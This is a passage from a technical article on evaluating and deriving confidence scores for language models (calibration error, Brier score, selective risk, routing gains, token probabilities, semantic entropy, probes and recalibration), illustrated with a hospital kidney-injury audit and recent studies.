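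The extra weight on confident errors is sometimes appropriate. A hospital that accepts only the most confident tenth of answers has good reason to care about errors among them. But it would do better to measure selective risk at 10% coverage than to rely on an average that includes coverage levels it will never use.

### Measuring the numbers themselves

Ranking measures don't show whether a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of being right. The usual test is expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy, and average the differences, weighting each bin by its size:

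ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b. Suppose one bin holds the scores above 0.7 and another holds the rest. The five answers in the upper bin have an average confidence of 0.85 and an accuracy of 0.80, a difference of 0.05. In the lower bin, the values are 0.60 and 0.40, a difference of 0.20. The ECE is therefore 0.125. With bins of width 0.1 it would be 0.265 for the same answers, so two ECEs are comparable only if the binning is the same. Small bins also pick up a lot of chance variation.

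The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence score and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so it needs no bins. Lower is better, and the ten answers score 0.196. The Brier score reflects both calibration and ranking, so a change in it doesn't show which of the two changed. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, rescaling the confidence scores of Qwen3-14B, an open model from 2025, cut the Brier score on trivia questions from 0.314 to 0.189. The AUROC stayed at 0.779 because the rescaling left the order of the answers unchanged.

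### Utility with a penalty for errors

A utility measure scores the decisions themselves. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* gives 1 − t points for a right answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for declining, where t is the confidence threshold the user asks for. With C right answers and E wrong ones among n questions, the average is

U = [(1 − t) · C − t · E] / n.

At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses three times as many points as a right one earns. Answering the top five questions in the example gives (4 × 0.25 − 1 × 0.75)/10, or 0.025 points per question. Answering all ten gives −0.15.

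Rejecting every question scores zero, so a useful system has to score above that. Good ranking alone doesn't guarantee a positive score. A separate scorer trained on trivia raised AUROC from 0.648 to 0.787 on NQ-Open, a set of questions from real web searches. But its average utility over thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85 was −0.012, slightly worse than rejecting every question.

Subramani and colleagues divide total utility by what perfect decisions would earn. Each right answer accepted adds 1 − t to the total, and each wrong answer withheld adds t. The top-five rule gets 3.25 of a possible 4.5, or 72%. Rejecting everything gets 67%, so a score that sounds high may be only slightly better than using no model.

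The next table applies the measures to the same ten answers with four sets of scores. ECE uses the two bins from before, and utility uses t = 0.75.

| Confidence scores | AURC | AUROC | ECE | Brier | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 0.189 | 0.83 | 0.125 | 0.196 | 0.025 |
| Every score halved | 0.189 | 0.83 | 0.238 | 0.262 | 0 |
| 0.6 for every answer | 0.400 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.240 | 0 |
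| 0.75 if right, 0.25 if wrong | 0.113 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.063 | 0.150 |

The constant score has a perfect ECE, while the scores that perfectly separate right answers from wrong ones have the worst. This is why Subramani and colleagues consider calibration error alone a poor guide to trust. Halving the scores changes only ECE, the Brier score and utility, which falls to zero because no score then reaches the 0.75 threshold.

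### Comparing systems at matched coverage

The opening section compared a model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right with one that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. No single number shows which is better at choosing what to withhold because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, any score over all questions has to give a rejection some value. Overall accuracy counts a rejection as a wrong answer, the error rate over all questions counts it as a right one, and accuracy minus the error rate puts it halfway between.

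Utility gives a rejection an explicit value, but which model scores higher then depends on the penalty for an error. If a right answer earns one point and a rejection earns zero, the 80% model has the higher total when the penalty is below about 8.4 points, and the 5% model does when it is above that.

Selective risk can be misleading when reported without coverage. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, one confidence filter released only two of 2,000 trivia answers at a threshold of 0.85. Both were right, so its selective risk was 0%. On the 500 web questions, it released only one answer, which was wrong, so its selective risk was 100%.

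The solution is to compare error rates at matched coverage. If one system's coverage is fixed, the researcher adjusts the other's threshold until both answer the same share of questions. Suppose a second model, trained to say "I don't know", answers seven of the ten example questions and gets two wrong. The small model also gets two wrong when it answers seven, so both have a selective risk of 29%. Comparing the second model's 29% with the small model's 20% at half coverage would wrongly suggest that the second model is worse.

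Two systems with the same risk at the same coverage may still have reached it differently. Zhang and colleagues split the risk at coverage c into

r(c) = e/c − A − [(1 − c)/c] · W.

Here e is the starting model's error rate before any rejections. A is the number of wrong answers that training corrected, minus the number of right answers it made wrong, divided by the number of questions answered. W is the share of withheld questions that the starting model would have got wrong. When the small model answers its top seven questions, A is zero and W is 2/3, because it withholds two wrong answers and one right one. The trained model could have reached the same 29% error rate by answering better, even if it were worse at choosing which questions to withhold. For example, it could have corrected one earlier mistake but withheld only one wrong answer and two right ones.

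A comparison at matched coverage holds only at the coverage tested, because risk–coverage curves can cross. When a model declines a question on its own, it produces no draft answer, so a confidence threshold can only reduce the number of questions it answers.

### Two tests of rejection

In the most common kind of test, every question has a right answer, and the system should withhold its model's wrong answers. All the measures described so far are for this kind of test. Another kind checks whether the system detects when none of the given options is right.

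Chuang and colleagues built such a test by removing the correct option from half of the questions in two multiple-choice sets. They treated a low confidence score as a choice of "none of the above". The true rejection rate is the share of questions with no correct option that the system rejects, and the false rejection rate is the share of intact questions that it rejects. Plotting one rate against the other as the confidence threshold changes gives a curve, and the area under it is again an AUROC. This AUROC measures how well confidence separates intact questions from those with no correct option, rather than right answers from wrong ones.

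The usual test and the rejection test can score the same decision differently. Suppose the right option is missing from the questions ranked 4, 9 and 10 in the example, while the model got question 7 wrong even though the right option was there. Withholding the bottom five answers rejects two of the three questions with no right option, a true rejection rate of 67%. It also rejects three of the seven questions that have one, a false rejection rate of 43%. Question 7 is among those three, so withholding its answer counts as a false rejection, even though it prevents an error on the usual test.

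Both abilities matter in the kidney audit because a baseline creatinine value may be missing from the record, or the model may have failed to find it.

Tests with many impossible questions can also make rejection look more dependable than it would be in use. Suppose a system rejects 80% of impossible questions (its true rejection rate) and 20% of answerable ones (its false rejection rate). If half the test questions are impossible, 80% of its rejections are justified. In a hospital where only 5% of records lack the necessary data, only 17% of its rejections would be justified.

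### What routing recovers

For routing, researchers usually plot the accuracy of the whole system against the routing rate. Jitkrittum and colleagues plot error instead of accuracy and call this a deferral curve. In the example, the small model alone gets six questions right and the expert alone gets eight. Sending the expert only the five questions on which the small model is least confident also gives eight right answers, with half as many calls to the expert. Sending five questions at random would give seven right answers on average.

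*RouteLLM* measures this as the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (system − small model) / (expert − small model).

*RouteLLM* (2024) uses performance gap recovered (PGR) to show how much of the difference between two models a router recovers. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) credits the measure to work by Burns and colleagues on training strong models with labels from weaker ones. In the example, routing the bottom five questions to the expert gives a PGR of 100%, while random routing at the same rate averages 50%. Sending every question to the expert also gives a PGR of 100% but saves no expert calls, so PGR means little without the routing rate.

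*RouteLLM* therefore adds two measures. One averages PGR over routing rates, which gives 90% for the example and 50% for random routing. The other is the smallest share of calls that must go to the stronger model to reach a target PGR. In the example, reaching 100% requires sending four of the ten questions to the stronger model.

PGR can exceed 100% if the models make different mistakes. When the system keeps the top three answers and routes the other seven questions, it gets nine right, for a PGR of 150%. The ratio is unstable when the two models have similar accuracies, such as 80.0% and 80.5%, because the entire gap is then only half a percentage point.

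The best routing rate depends on c, the penalty for each deferral, so a curve alone doesn't show which rate to use. At c = 0.1, routing 70% of the example questions gives the lowest total penalty per question, 0.17 (0.1 for errors plus 0.07 for deferrals). At c = 0.5, routing only the question with the lowest confidence gives the lowest total, 0.35.

### Checking a claimed gain

A mixture of a weak and a strong model is usually more accurate than the weak one alone, even when questions are assigned at random. A claimed gain should therefore be compared with random routing at the same cost. *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (2026) tested commercial routers against a random choice between Gemini 3.7 Flash and Opus 5. The random choice beat every router except vLLM Semantic Router, which the researchers had fitted to their own training data. No commercial router beat random routing even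 when the random choice was limited to the models available to that router. Most of them sent nearly all the questions from a given source to one model, so they were probably detecting the source of a question rather than its difficulty.

Random routing can also be too easy to beat when many of the available models are weak. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) cites average scores from *LLMRouterBench* (2026), a large comparison of routers. Choosing a model at random scored 48.8 and a trained router called RouterDC scored 61.3, but using the best single model for every question scored 68.0. The best router scored 71.9, and an ideal router that always found a model with the right answer when there was one would have scored 91.6. *LLMRouterBench* found that routers often missed the right model when only one could answer.

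Researchers should also report how often a router chooses each model. *Task- and Session-Level Model Routing* (2026) found that three of four open-source routers sent all or nearly all questions to the same tier of model. One of them led on three benchmarks, but a comparison with always using one tier showed that its advantage came from the tier it happened to default to rather than from good routing.

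Fine-tuning can also make routing look more effective than it is. Chuang and colleagues fine-tuned their small models on the kinds of question they would face, but not the larger Llama-3-70B. This is realistic for a user who can't afford to fine-tune a large model, and on some question sets the combined system could match the large model while routing well under half the questions to it. But part of the gain may come from what the small model learned about the task, rather than from choosing the right questions to route. Researchers can separate the two effects by fine-tuning both models equally, or by comparing several confidence scores on the same fine-tuned model.

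The threshold has to be chosen on data separate from the test questions. In the example, routing seven questions gives nine right answers, but we know this is the best rate only because we have seen the results. Chuang and colleagues reported the lowest routing rate at which the system matched the larger model. That rate shows what was achievable, but a deployed system would have to fix its threshold beforehand and might miss it. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* used 500 questions for calibration and 2,000 others for testing, and did not use the test results to choose any model.

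Costs should include every model run, including those that only produce the confidence score. Suppose a call to the small model costs a tenth as much as a call to the expert. Answering ten questions with the small model and then routing five of them to the expert costs as much as six expert calls, compared with ten for sending every question to the expert. But one of the scores that Zhang and colleagues tested requires ten extra answers per question from the small model. At full price, these would raise the total to 16 expert calls, so it would be cheaper to send everything to the expert. Estimates of time saved should also include network delays, which Chuang and colleagues left out.

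Finally, judging which answers are right is easy for multiple-choice questions but much harder for free text. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* graded answers by matching them against a list of accepted wordings. A partial human review of 150 responses found 40 correct answers that the matching had marked wrong. The sample was deliberately chosen to cover different kinds of case, so it doesn't give an overall error rate. The corrections barely changed the main comparison on trivia.

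Language models can grade answers by meaning rather than wording, but the kind of mistakes they make matters as much as the number. Zhang and colleagues checked five graders against human labels on 300 outputs. The grader they chose, gpt-oss-20b, agreed with the humans 91% of the time, the lowest rate of the five. It accepted only one wrong answer, while the others accepted between 8 and 21, and nearly all its mistakes were right answers marked wrong. Such a grader is unlikely to make a system look safer than it is, but it can hide a very low error rate. If a grader marks 5% of right answers as wrong, a system with a true selective risk of 2% will have a measured risk of about 7%, and no threshold can bring the measured risk below 5%.

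## Reading confidence from a model not trained to report it

The measures in the previous section compare existing confidence scores. Most language models don't produce a score unprompted, but a developer can derive one from any of the seven signals in the table.

| Signal | What the system computes | Extra work per question | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | probability of the chosen option, or an average over the answer's tokens | none | token probabilities |
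| Margin | gap between the two likeliest tokens | none | probabilities of the top alternatives |
| Stated percentage | a number the model writes next to its answer | a few tokens | text only |
| P(True) | probability of "True" when the model is asked whether its answer is correct | one short call | token probabilities |
| Agreement | share of repeated answers that match | often 5 to 20 full answers | text only |
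| Semantic entropy | spread of repeated answers over different meanings | the same, plus comparing the meanings | text only, or token probabilities for the weighted form |
| Probe | output of a small classifier that reads the network's activations | very little, once trained | the model's weights |

### Token probabilities

A language model gives every possible next token a probability and then picks one. If the kidney model answers with a single token for one of its four verdicts, the probability of that token can serve as the confidence score. The margin, which is the gap between the top two probabilities, also takes the second most likely verdict into account. Suppose the model puts 0.62 on "yes". If "no" has 0.30, the margin is 0.32, but if the other three verdicts have about 0.13 each, it is 0.49. With only two options, the margin adds no information because it equals 2p − 1, where p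 is the top probability, and so ranks the answers in the same order as p.

For longer answers, multiplying the token probabilities penalizes length. Five tokens with a probability of 0.95 each give 0.77, while twenty give 0.36. Developers therefore usually average the logarithms over the T tokens of the answer:

s = (1/T) · Σ log p_t

This converts back to a probability of 0.95 for both answers. That probability is the inverse of perplexity, a standard measure of how unlikely a text is under a model.

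Averaging token probabilities can hide a low probability on the one word that matters. Suppose a twenty-token sentence about the patient has nineteen routine tokens with a probability of 0.99 and one token, which decides between injury and no injury, with a probability of 0.30. The geometric mean is 0.93, which would pass the hospital's threshold of 0.8. Using the lowest token probability would catch this case, but it would also flag answers for unusual phrasing.

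### Asking the model how sure it is

The simplest signal is a percentage that the model writes with its answer. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) compares this percentage with token probability on 2,522 questions from the US medical licensing exam. Nine models, all from 2024 or earlier, gave an answer letter and a confidence from 0 to 100, and the researchers recorded the probability each model assigned to its letter. The table gives the AUROC (the chance that a right answer scores higher than a wrong one) for six of the models.

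| Model | Stated percentage | Token probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Llama 3.1-70b | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 2-27b | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.52 | 0.70 |

Token probability ranked the answers better than the stated percentages did for all nine models. The stated percentages were nearly always above 80 and came in multiples of five, and GPT-3.5's median was 100, so a threshold could do little to separate the answers.

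The difference is large enough to matter in practice. With the best threshold for each signal, the published rates imply that GPT-4o would answer about 72% of the questions with a 2% error rate using token probability, and about 62% with a 5% error rate using its stated percentage. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the thresholds on the same questions. The best threshold for GPT-4o's token probability was 100% after rounding, so an operator who read that probability as the chance of a correct answer and set the threshold at 90% would let many more errors through. Recalibration can correct such values without changing their order.

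Token probability did much worse for small models on exam questions from mainland China, with an AUROC of 0.56 for Phi-3-Mini and 0.59 for Llama 3.1-8b. A score that works in one language may therefore need retesting in another.

Stated confidence can be much better in newer models, though this varies. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (Burleigh, 2026) tested three small commercial models on judging whether students' explanations of maths problems met a marking criterion. Each model gave its verdict, then the probability that it was correct. Over 2,100 verdicts, the AUROC was 0.857 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.757 for GPT-5.4-nano and 0.678 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Gemini used only three different values, nearly all close to 100%. Haiku was also less confident, on average, about cases where human markers had disagreed (0.83 compared with 0.91). Bentegeac and colleagues used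 a different task, answering a medical exam, so comparing the results doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the models themselves.

To compute P(True), the system shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is correct, and divides the probability of the reply "True" by the combined probability of "True" and "False". If these two probabilities are 0.54 and 0.18, the score is 0.54/(0.54 + 0.18), or 0.75. Unlike answer probability, P(True) doesn't depend directly on how the answer was worded. But it relies on the model being able to check its own answer, and a model that lacks a fact when answering usually lacks it when checking too.

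*Confident or Seek Stronger* (Chuang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared signals for routing. It found that P(True) predicted errors well for Phi-3.5-mini, a small open model from 2024, on one set of arithmetic problems but failed on a set of common-sense questions.

### Agreement across repeated answers

A system can also ask the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of words, and measure how often the answers match. The agreement score is the share of answers that match the most common one, so 12 matching answers out of 20 give a score of 0.6. This works with any model that returns text, but the model has to generate several answers to each question. The score also ignores how the other answers are spread. A A A B B and A A A B C both score 0.6, although the second set is more scattered.

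Entropy takes the whole spread into account. It is zero when every answer is the same and rises as the answers scatter. For free text, the system first has to group answers that mean the same thing, and the result is called semantic entropy. As *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes the method, two answers belong together if each one implies the other, which a separate language model usually judges. "The patient has severe kidney injury" implies "the patient has kidney injury", but not the reverse, so these two would go into different groups. If a share q_c of the answers falls into group c,

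H = −Σ q_c log₂ q_c.

Suppose the kidney model gives these five answers:

- "Yes, creatinine rose enough to meet the criteria."
- "The patient developed acute kidney injury."
- "Acute kidney injury is present."
- "No, there was no acute kidney injury."
- "The record has no baseline value."

If the system puts the first three answers in one group, the shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the entropy is 1.37 bits. Comparing exact wording would produce five groups and an entropy of 2.32 bits, the maximum for five answers. The system needs to reverse the scale so that a higher score means more confidence, for example by subtracting the entropy from its maximum.

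The original form of semantic entropy weights each answer by its probability, so *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for detecting false statements, requires the log-probability of every sampled answer. The version in the example only counts answers, and *ShED-HD* (2025) notes that this version works with models that return only text.

Neither version detects an error that the model repeats every time. If all five answers give the same wrong verdict, the entropy is zero. The most common answer can also be right when the answers disagree.

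### Does sampling pay for itself?

*Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Mudgal, 2026) uses the semantic entropy of five answers from a small model to decide which questions to send to a larger one. The small models had between 360 million and 1 billion parameters, and the larger ones had at most 4 billion. In one example, Qwen2.5-0.5B answered D, A, B, D and C. The entropy was 1.92 bits, above the threshold of 1.34, so the question went to a 3-billion-parameter model, which correctly answered B.

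Over five sets of questions, routing by semantic entropy raised accuracy by an average of 22 percentage points when the larger model came from a different family and 6.8 points when it came from the same family. The difference is mostly due to the quality of the larger models. For SmolLM2-360M, the average gain was 26 points with Phi-3.5-mini as the expert and 3 points with SmolLM2-1.7B. Gemma3-1B tended to repeat the same wrong answers, so its entropy stayed near zero, and routing lowered accuracy by an average of 3 points.

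These results are weaker evidence for semantic entropy than they may seem. Each comes from only 20 to 50 questions, and the comparison didn't include routing the same number of questions at random. On one set the system sent 80% of questions to Phi-3.5-mini, so most of the gain there may come from using a better model. Guessing would score about 50% on WinoGrande, a set of two-option common-sense questions, but on their own Llama-3.2-1B scored 0% and Qwen2.5-0.5B at most 8%. Many of their answers were probably in a format the grading couldn't parse.

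Mudgal also concluded that token probabilities are useless in such small models, because per-token entropy was close to zero in 32 of 35 tests, whether the answer was right or wrong. But a model that gave "D" a probability above 0.999 would almost never produce four different letters in five attempts. The recorded probabilities may therefore come from a different prompt or processing step than the sampled answers.

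Handing off questions when a model's answers disagree can be only modestly better than choosing them at random. In *Frugal Knowledge Graph Construction with Local LLMs* (2026), Phi-4 made five attempts at each of 500 questions that required combining several facts, and the system handed off those where the attempts disagreed too much. When it handed off 45% of the questions, the system got 55.2% right, compared with 52.4% for random routing. The study also found Phi-4's stated confidence useless for choosing which questions to hand off.

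Combining agreement with stated confidence may work better than either alone. *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tested four commercial models on 94 multiple-choice cases with ultrasound and other images. Each model answered every case 20 times and stated its confidence as a percentage each time. An option's combined score is its share of the 20 answers multiplied by the average confidence the model stated when choosing it. If a model chooses option A in 12 of the 20 answers, with an average confidence of 80%, the option's score is 0.6 × 80, or 48. The table gives the AUROC for three of the scores tested.

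| Model | First stated percentage | Agreement over 20 answers | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.532 | 0.790 | 0.826 |
| GPT-5 | 0.719 | 0.740 | 0.767 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.706 | 0.668 | 0.676 |
| GPT-4o | 0.597 | 0.577 | 0.629 |

The combined score did best for three of the models, while the first stated percentage did best for Claude. With only 94 cases, most of these differences could easily be due to chance. Gemini is the clear exception, since its first stated percentage was barely better than guessing and its combined score was the best in the study. For GPT-5, the combined score improved AUROC by less than 0.05 over a single stated percentage and required twenty times as many calls.

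### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input and predicts whether its answer is right. To train one, a developer collects answers, marks them right or wrong, and records the model's activations for each one. In Chuang, Yu and colleagues' comparison, the probe was a four-layer network that read the activations of one layer near the end of the model. Running a probe adds very little computation to each answer. Most of the work is in collecting and marking the answers, and a developer who changes the language model normally has to train a new probe.

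*Confident or Seek Stronger* tested eight confidence signals on 14 sets of questions, using eight open models from 2023 and 2024 with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The three that consistently did best for routing were a probe trained on the same kind of questions, a probe trained on the other 13 sets, and perplexity. Stated percentages did poorly. The second probe's success suggests that activations carry some general sign of error, though all 14 sets were standard test questions, which differ much less from each other than from a hospital's records. Perplexity needed no training, so it is a sensible first choice for anyone with access to token probabilities. The study measured agreement between answers only by word overlap, so it doesn't show how a probe compares with semantic entropy.

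A probe can also learn to predict something other than correctness. *Semantic Entropy Probes* trains one to estimate, from a single answer, whether the semantic entropy would be high or low. Once trained, the probe doesn't need repeated answers to each question, and the training questions don't need answer keys. Because it learns to predict inconsistency, the probe, like semantic entropy, is weak at detecting errors that the model repeats every time. Other probes predict where two models will disagree.

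### The same score on different kinds of output

The same model's confidence score can be a good guide for one kind of answer and a poor one for another. Mansoori, Scarinci and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cascade Routing for Structured Attribute Generation with Heterogeneous Confidence*, studied this at Amazon with a version of Qwen3-4B that fills in product details, such as colour or weight, from a description. The model writes a value, or abstains if no valid value applies or the description doesn't supply one. The score was the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, excluding formatting tokens.

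On about 408,000 test examples, the score's AUROC was 0.743 for values and 0.715 for abstentions. A threshold is less useful for abstentions than the AUROC suggests, because about 75% of the correct abstentions and 47% of the wrong ones scored in the same narrow band at the top of the scale. The model was also right in 88% of its abstentions, compared with 79% of its values, so there were fewer errors to find. One likely reason for the overlap is that an abstention uses much the same words each time, so its probability depends mostly on how readily the model abstains and less on whether the product description really lacks the value.

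The differences between kinds of value were larger. AUROC was 0.86 for numbers but 0.72 for free text, probably because a number has few correct spellings, while a text value such as "navy" could equally be "dark blue". With one threshold for everything (an average token probability of about 0.95), the system would have deferred 48% of the text values and 14% of the yes-or-no values, although their error rates were similar, at 22% and 19%. By setting a separate threshold for each kind of value and keeping all the abstentions, Mansoori and colleagues reduced the routing rate from 26.4% to 19.3% with almost the same share of correct values.

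The kidney audit has the same mixture of outputs, so a hospital that lets its model answer "indeterminate" should separately check how well confidence works for that verdict. It may need a different threshold for "indeterminate" than for "yes" and "no".

### Confidence when information is missing

A model's confidence should fall when the model lacks information it needs to answer. Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, tested whether this happens with 500 questions from Indian medical entrance exams. They first added warnings that the clinical details might be incomplete. Stated confidence hardly changed. GPT-4o's average, for example, went from 0.91 to 0.90 under the strongest warning. This steady confidence is reasonable, because the warnings removed nothing from the questions and the models answered them about as accurately as before, but the researchers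 treat it as a failure to respond to uncertainty.

In a second, more revealing test, they replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer", which then counted as the right choice.

| Model | Chose "insufficient information" | Average stated confidence, original questions | Average stated confidence, correct option removed | Wrong with confidence above 0.8 |
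|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 0.91 | 0.86 | 42.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 36.8% | 0.90 | 0.87 | 42.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.8% | 0.99 | 1.00 | 76.0% |
| GPT-5 | 19.2% | 0.81 | 0.69 | 18.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 15.6% | 0.91 | 0.97 | 82.8% |

GPT-5 was one of the worst models at choosing to abstain but had the most useful confidence score. A threshold of 0.8 would have withheld about 77% of its wrong answers, compared with 31% for GPT-4o and 2% for Llama. An outside threshold can therefore be useful even when the model has the option to decline. But this threshold would probably withhold many of GPT-5's correct answers too, because the model's average confidence on the original questions was only 0.81.

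Token probabilities would have helped with some of the models. Llama's average probability for its chosen option was 0.28, close to an even split between four options, while its average stated confidence was 0.97. GPT-4o's average token probability was 0.88, slightly higher than its stated confidence, so using token probabilities instead would probably not have made it more cautious. GPT-5's interface didn't provide them.

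The test removed only the correct option and kept all the clinical details, so it doesn't quite measure what happens when a patient's record is incomplete. A model could reasonably avoid choosing "insufficient information" when the question contained enough to work out the answer. If a baseline creatinine value were missing, however, nobody could determine the right verdict from the record.

Stated confidence was also unreliable when some of the information given to a model was wrong. In *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools*, Omar, Gorenshtien and colleagues (2026) asked 21 models to choose between a genuine excerpt from a clinical guideline and an altered one, and to give their confidence from 0 to 1. Their confidence averaged 0.747 when they chose correctly and 0.654 when they didn't. But only two models, DeepSeek Reasoner and GPT-4.1, were significantly more confident in their correct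 choices, so much of the gap may reflect differences between models rather than between cases.

Confidence was 0.90 or more in 35.5% of the wrong choices, according to the study's results section (its discussion gives 44.3%). A threshold of 0.9 would therefore have let through at least a third of them. The share was much higher for some of the smaller models, at 75.7% for GPT-4o-mini and 85.1% for GPT-4.1-nano.

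### What commercial interfaces provide

The newest commercial models offer fewer of these signals than many older ones. Burleigh notes that Anthropic's interface doesn't return token probabilities. According to OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, they are available only when the model's step-by-step reasoning is switched off. Developers can switch it off in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol.

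Google has also stopped returning token probabilities from its newer Gemini models. In July 2025, Dong (*Unlock Gemini's reasoning*) announced that Gemini models on Google's cloud platform could return token probabilities and the most likely alternative tokens. When a developer asked on Google's forum why these no longer worked (J_Kvt, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*), the reply was that the 3.x models no longer return them and that this was intended.

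For models like these, a developer can still use stated percentages, agreement and the version of semantic entropy that counts answers. Answer probability, the margin and P(True) all need token probabilities, and a probe needs the model's weights. These requirements are less restrictive in a cascade, where the decision to defer depends on the first model's score. A hospital that runs a small open model on its own machines can use any of the seven signals for that decision, even if the larger model it defers to returns only text.

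## Calibration, ranking and what each is good for

A confidence score of 0.8 rarely means an 80% chance of being right until it has been recalibrated, or checked against past answers and corrected. Recalibration takes little work, but it usually can't provide the better routing that developers often expect, because it changes the values of the scores and not their order. Some decisions still require it.

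### Three ways to recalibrate a score

Suppose the kidney model has answered 400 yes-or-no questions about old records, and a doctor has marked every answer right or wrong. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the model gave only four different scores, each to 100 answers. Each method below fits a curve that turns a raw score into an estimated chance that the answer is right.

| Raw score | Right out of 100 | Temperature scaling | Logistic scaling | Isotonic regression |
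|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 88 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| 0.85 | 64 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| 0.70 | 68 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| 0.55 | 40 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.40 |

Temperature scaling divides the model's logits, the raw numbers it converts into probabilities, by a single number T. With two options, this is the same as taking the log-odds of the score p, ln(p/(1 − p)), dividing by T and converting the result x back to a probability with 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Fitting picks the T that makes the doctor's marks most probable, which here is about 1.78. A score of 0.95 has log-odds of 2.94, which becomes 1.65 after dividing by 1.78 and converts back to 0.84. With two options, no value of T can move a score from above 0.5 to below it, so the bottom group's score stays above 0.5, at 0.53, although only 40% of its answers are right.

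Logistic scaling, also called Platt scaling, replaces the log-odds x with a + bx and fits a and b. Here a is −0.35 and b is 0.74. The constant a lets the method lower every score, so the bottom group falls to 0.45. Logistic scaling also works on scores that don't come from logits, such as agreement between repeated answers.

Isotonic regression assumes only that answers with higher scores are at least as likely to be right. It starts with the accuracy of each group of answers and merges neighbouring groups when the one with the higher score has the lower accuracy. The answers at 0.85 were right less often than those at 0.70, so it assigns both groups their combined accuracy of 66%.

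The average difference between score and accuracy over the four groups is 0.11 for the raw scores, 0.08 after temperature scaling, 0.06 after logistic scaling and 0.01 after isotonic regression. Isotonic regression is the most flexible of the three methods and can fit chance variation most closely, so this comparison overstates its advantage. If we group the answers by their new scores, isotonic regression always has a calibration error of exactly zero on the data used to fit it, however badly it does on new questions. A fair comparison needs a separate set of marked answers.

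### Why the same questions are passed on

A map is strictly increasing if a higher raw score always gets a higher new score. Temperature scaling with two options is strictly increasing, and so is logistic scaling when b is positive. If the hospital routes the 25% of questions with the lowest scores, it routes the 0.55 group with or without either correction. The corrections don't change which questions are routed at any other rate either, so the AUROC and the risk–coverage curve stay the same.

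Isotonic regression doesn't reverse the order of any two questions, but it creates ties. To route half of the 400 questions, the hospital would send the bottom group, then have to choose 100 of the 200 questions that now share a score of 0.66. Breaking the tie by raw score restores the original order. Choosing at random would do slightly better in this sample because the raw scores put the two tied groups in the wrong order, but a difference of four answers in 100 could easily be chance. Rabanser and Papernot advise against histogram binning, a cruder method that gives one value to a range of scores, because it discards the order within each range.

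Temperature scaling can change how questions rank by top probability when there are more than two options. In an example from Rabanser and Papernot, one question has a clear favourite and two equally weak alternatives, while another has two close contenders and a distant third. Their top probabilities are 0.576 and 0.512. At a temperature of 3, these become 0.411 and 0.428, so the second question ranks higher. In experiments, such swaps make very little difference.

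A fixed threshold behaves differently from a fixed routing rate. With its threshold of 0.8, the hospital accepts the top two groups by raw score, and 76% of those answers are right. After isotonic regression, it accepts only the top group, where 88% of answers are right, and the share it passes on rises from 50% to 75%. Raising the threshold to 0.9 on the raw scores would have had the same result.

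### Where the value of a score matters

The hospital set its threshold at 0.8 by treating a wrong answer as five times as bad as a rejection. This calculation requires probabilities. An answer with a raw score of 0.85 passes, but its chance of being right is 64%, so giving it has an expected penalty of 0.36, compared with 0.20 for rejecting the question. All three corrections bring the score below 0.8, which fixes the decision.

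With 400 marked answers, the hospital could also have skipped recalibration, tried every threshold on the raw scores and kept the one with the lowest total penalty. Calibration becomes more useful when the penalties change or differ between questions, as they do in the question set from Lei and colleagues, because the same fitted curve works for every threshold.

Comparing two models also requires scores on a common scale. The optimal deferral rule subtracts one model's chance of being right from the other's, and the difference is misleading if one model's scores are too low. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) tested open models on multiple-choice questions about patient records. Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B, both from 2024, had similar accuracy (95.7% and 95.0%) but different calibration errors (0.123 and 0.039). Several of the more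 accurate models were mildly underconfident. A system that always took the answer with the higher raw score could therefore favour a less accurate model because its scores run higher.

A doctor who sees "90%" beside a diagnosis will also take the number literally. In *OmniMed-Jev*, Tang and Chen (2026) trained a medical image model to output probabilities over listed options, and compared it with a version of the same model that writes its answer as text. On 200 image classification cases, calibration error was 0.26 for the text version and 0.08 for the probability version. To measure ranking separately, they split the Brier score into a calibration part and a part called resolution, which is higher when a model's more and less confident answers differ more in accuracy. Resolution was slightly lower for the probability version, at 0.086 compared with 0.094. Its scores are much better to show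 to a doctor, but by this measure no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The probability version also learned from more labels per image, so the output format may not explain all of the improvement in calibration.

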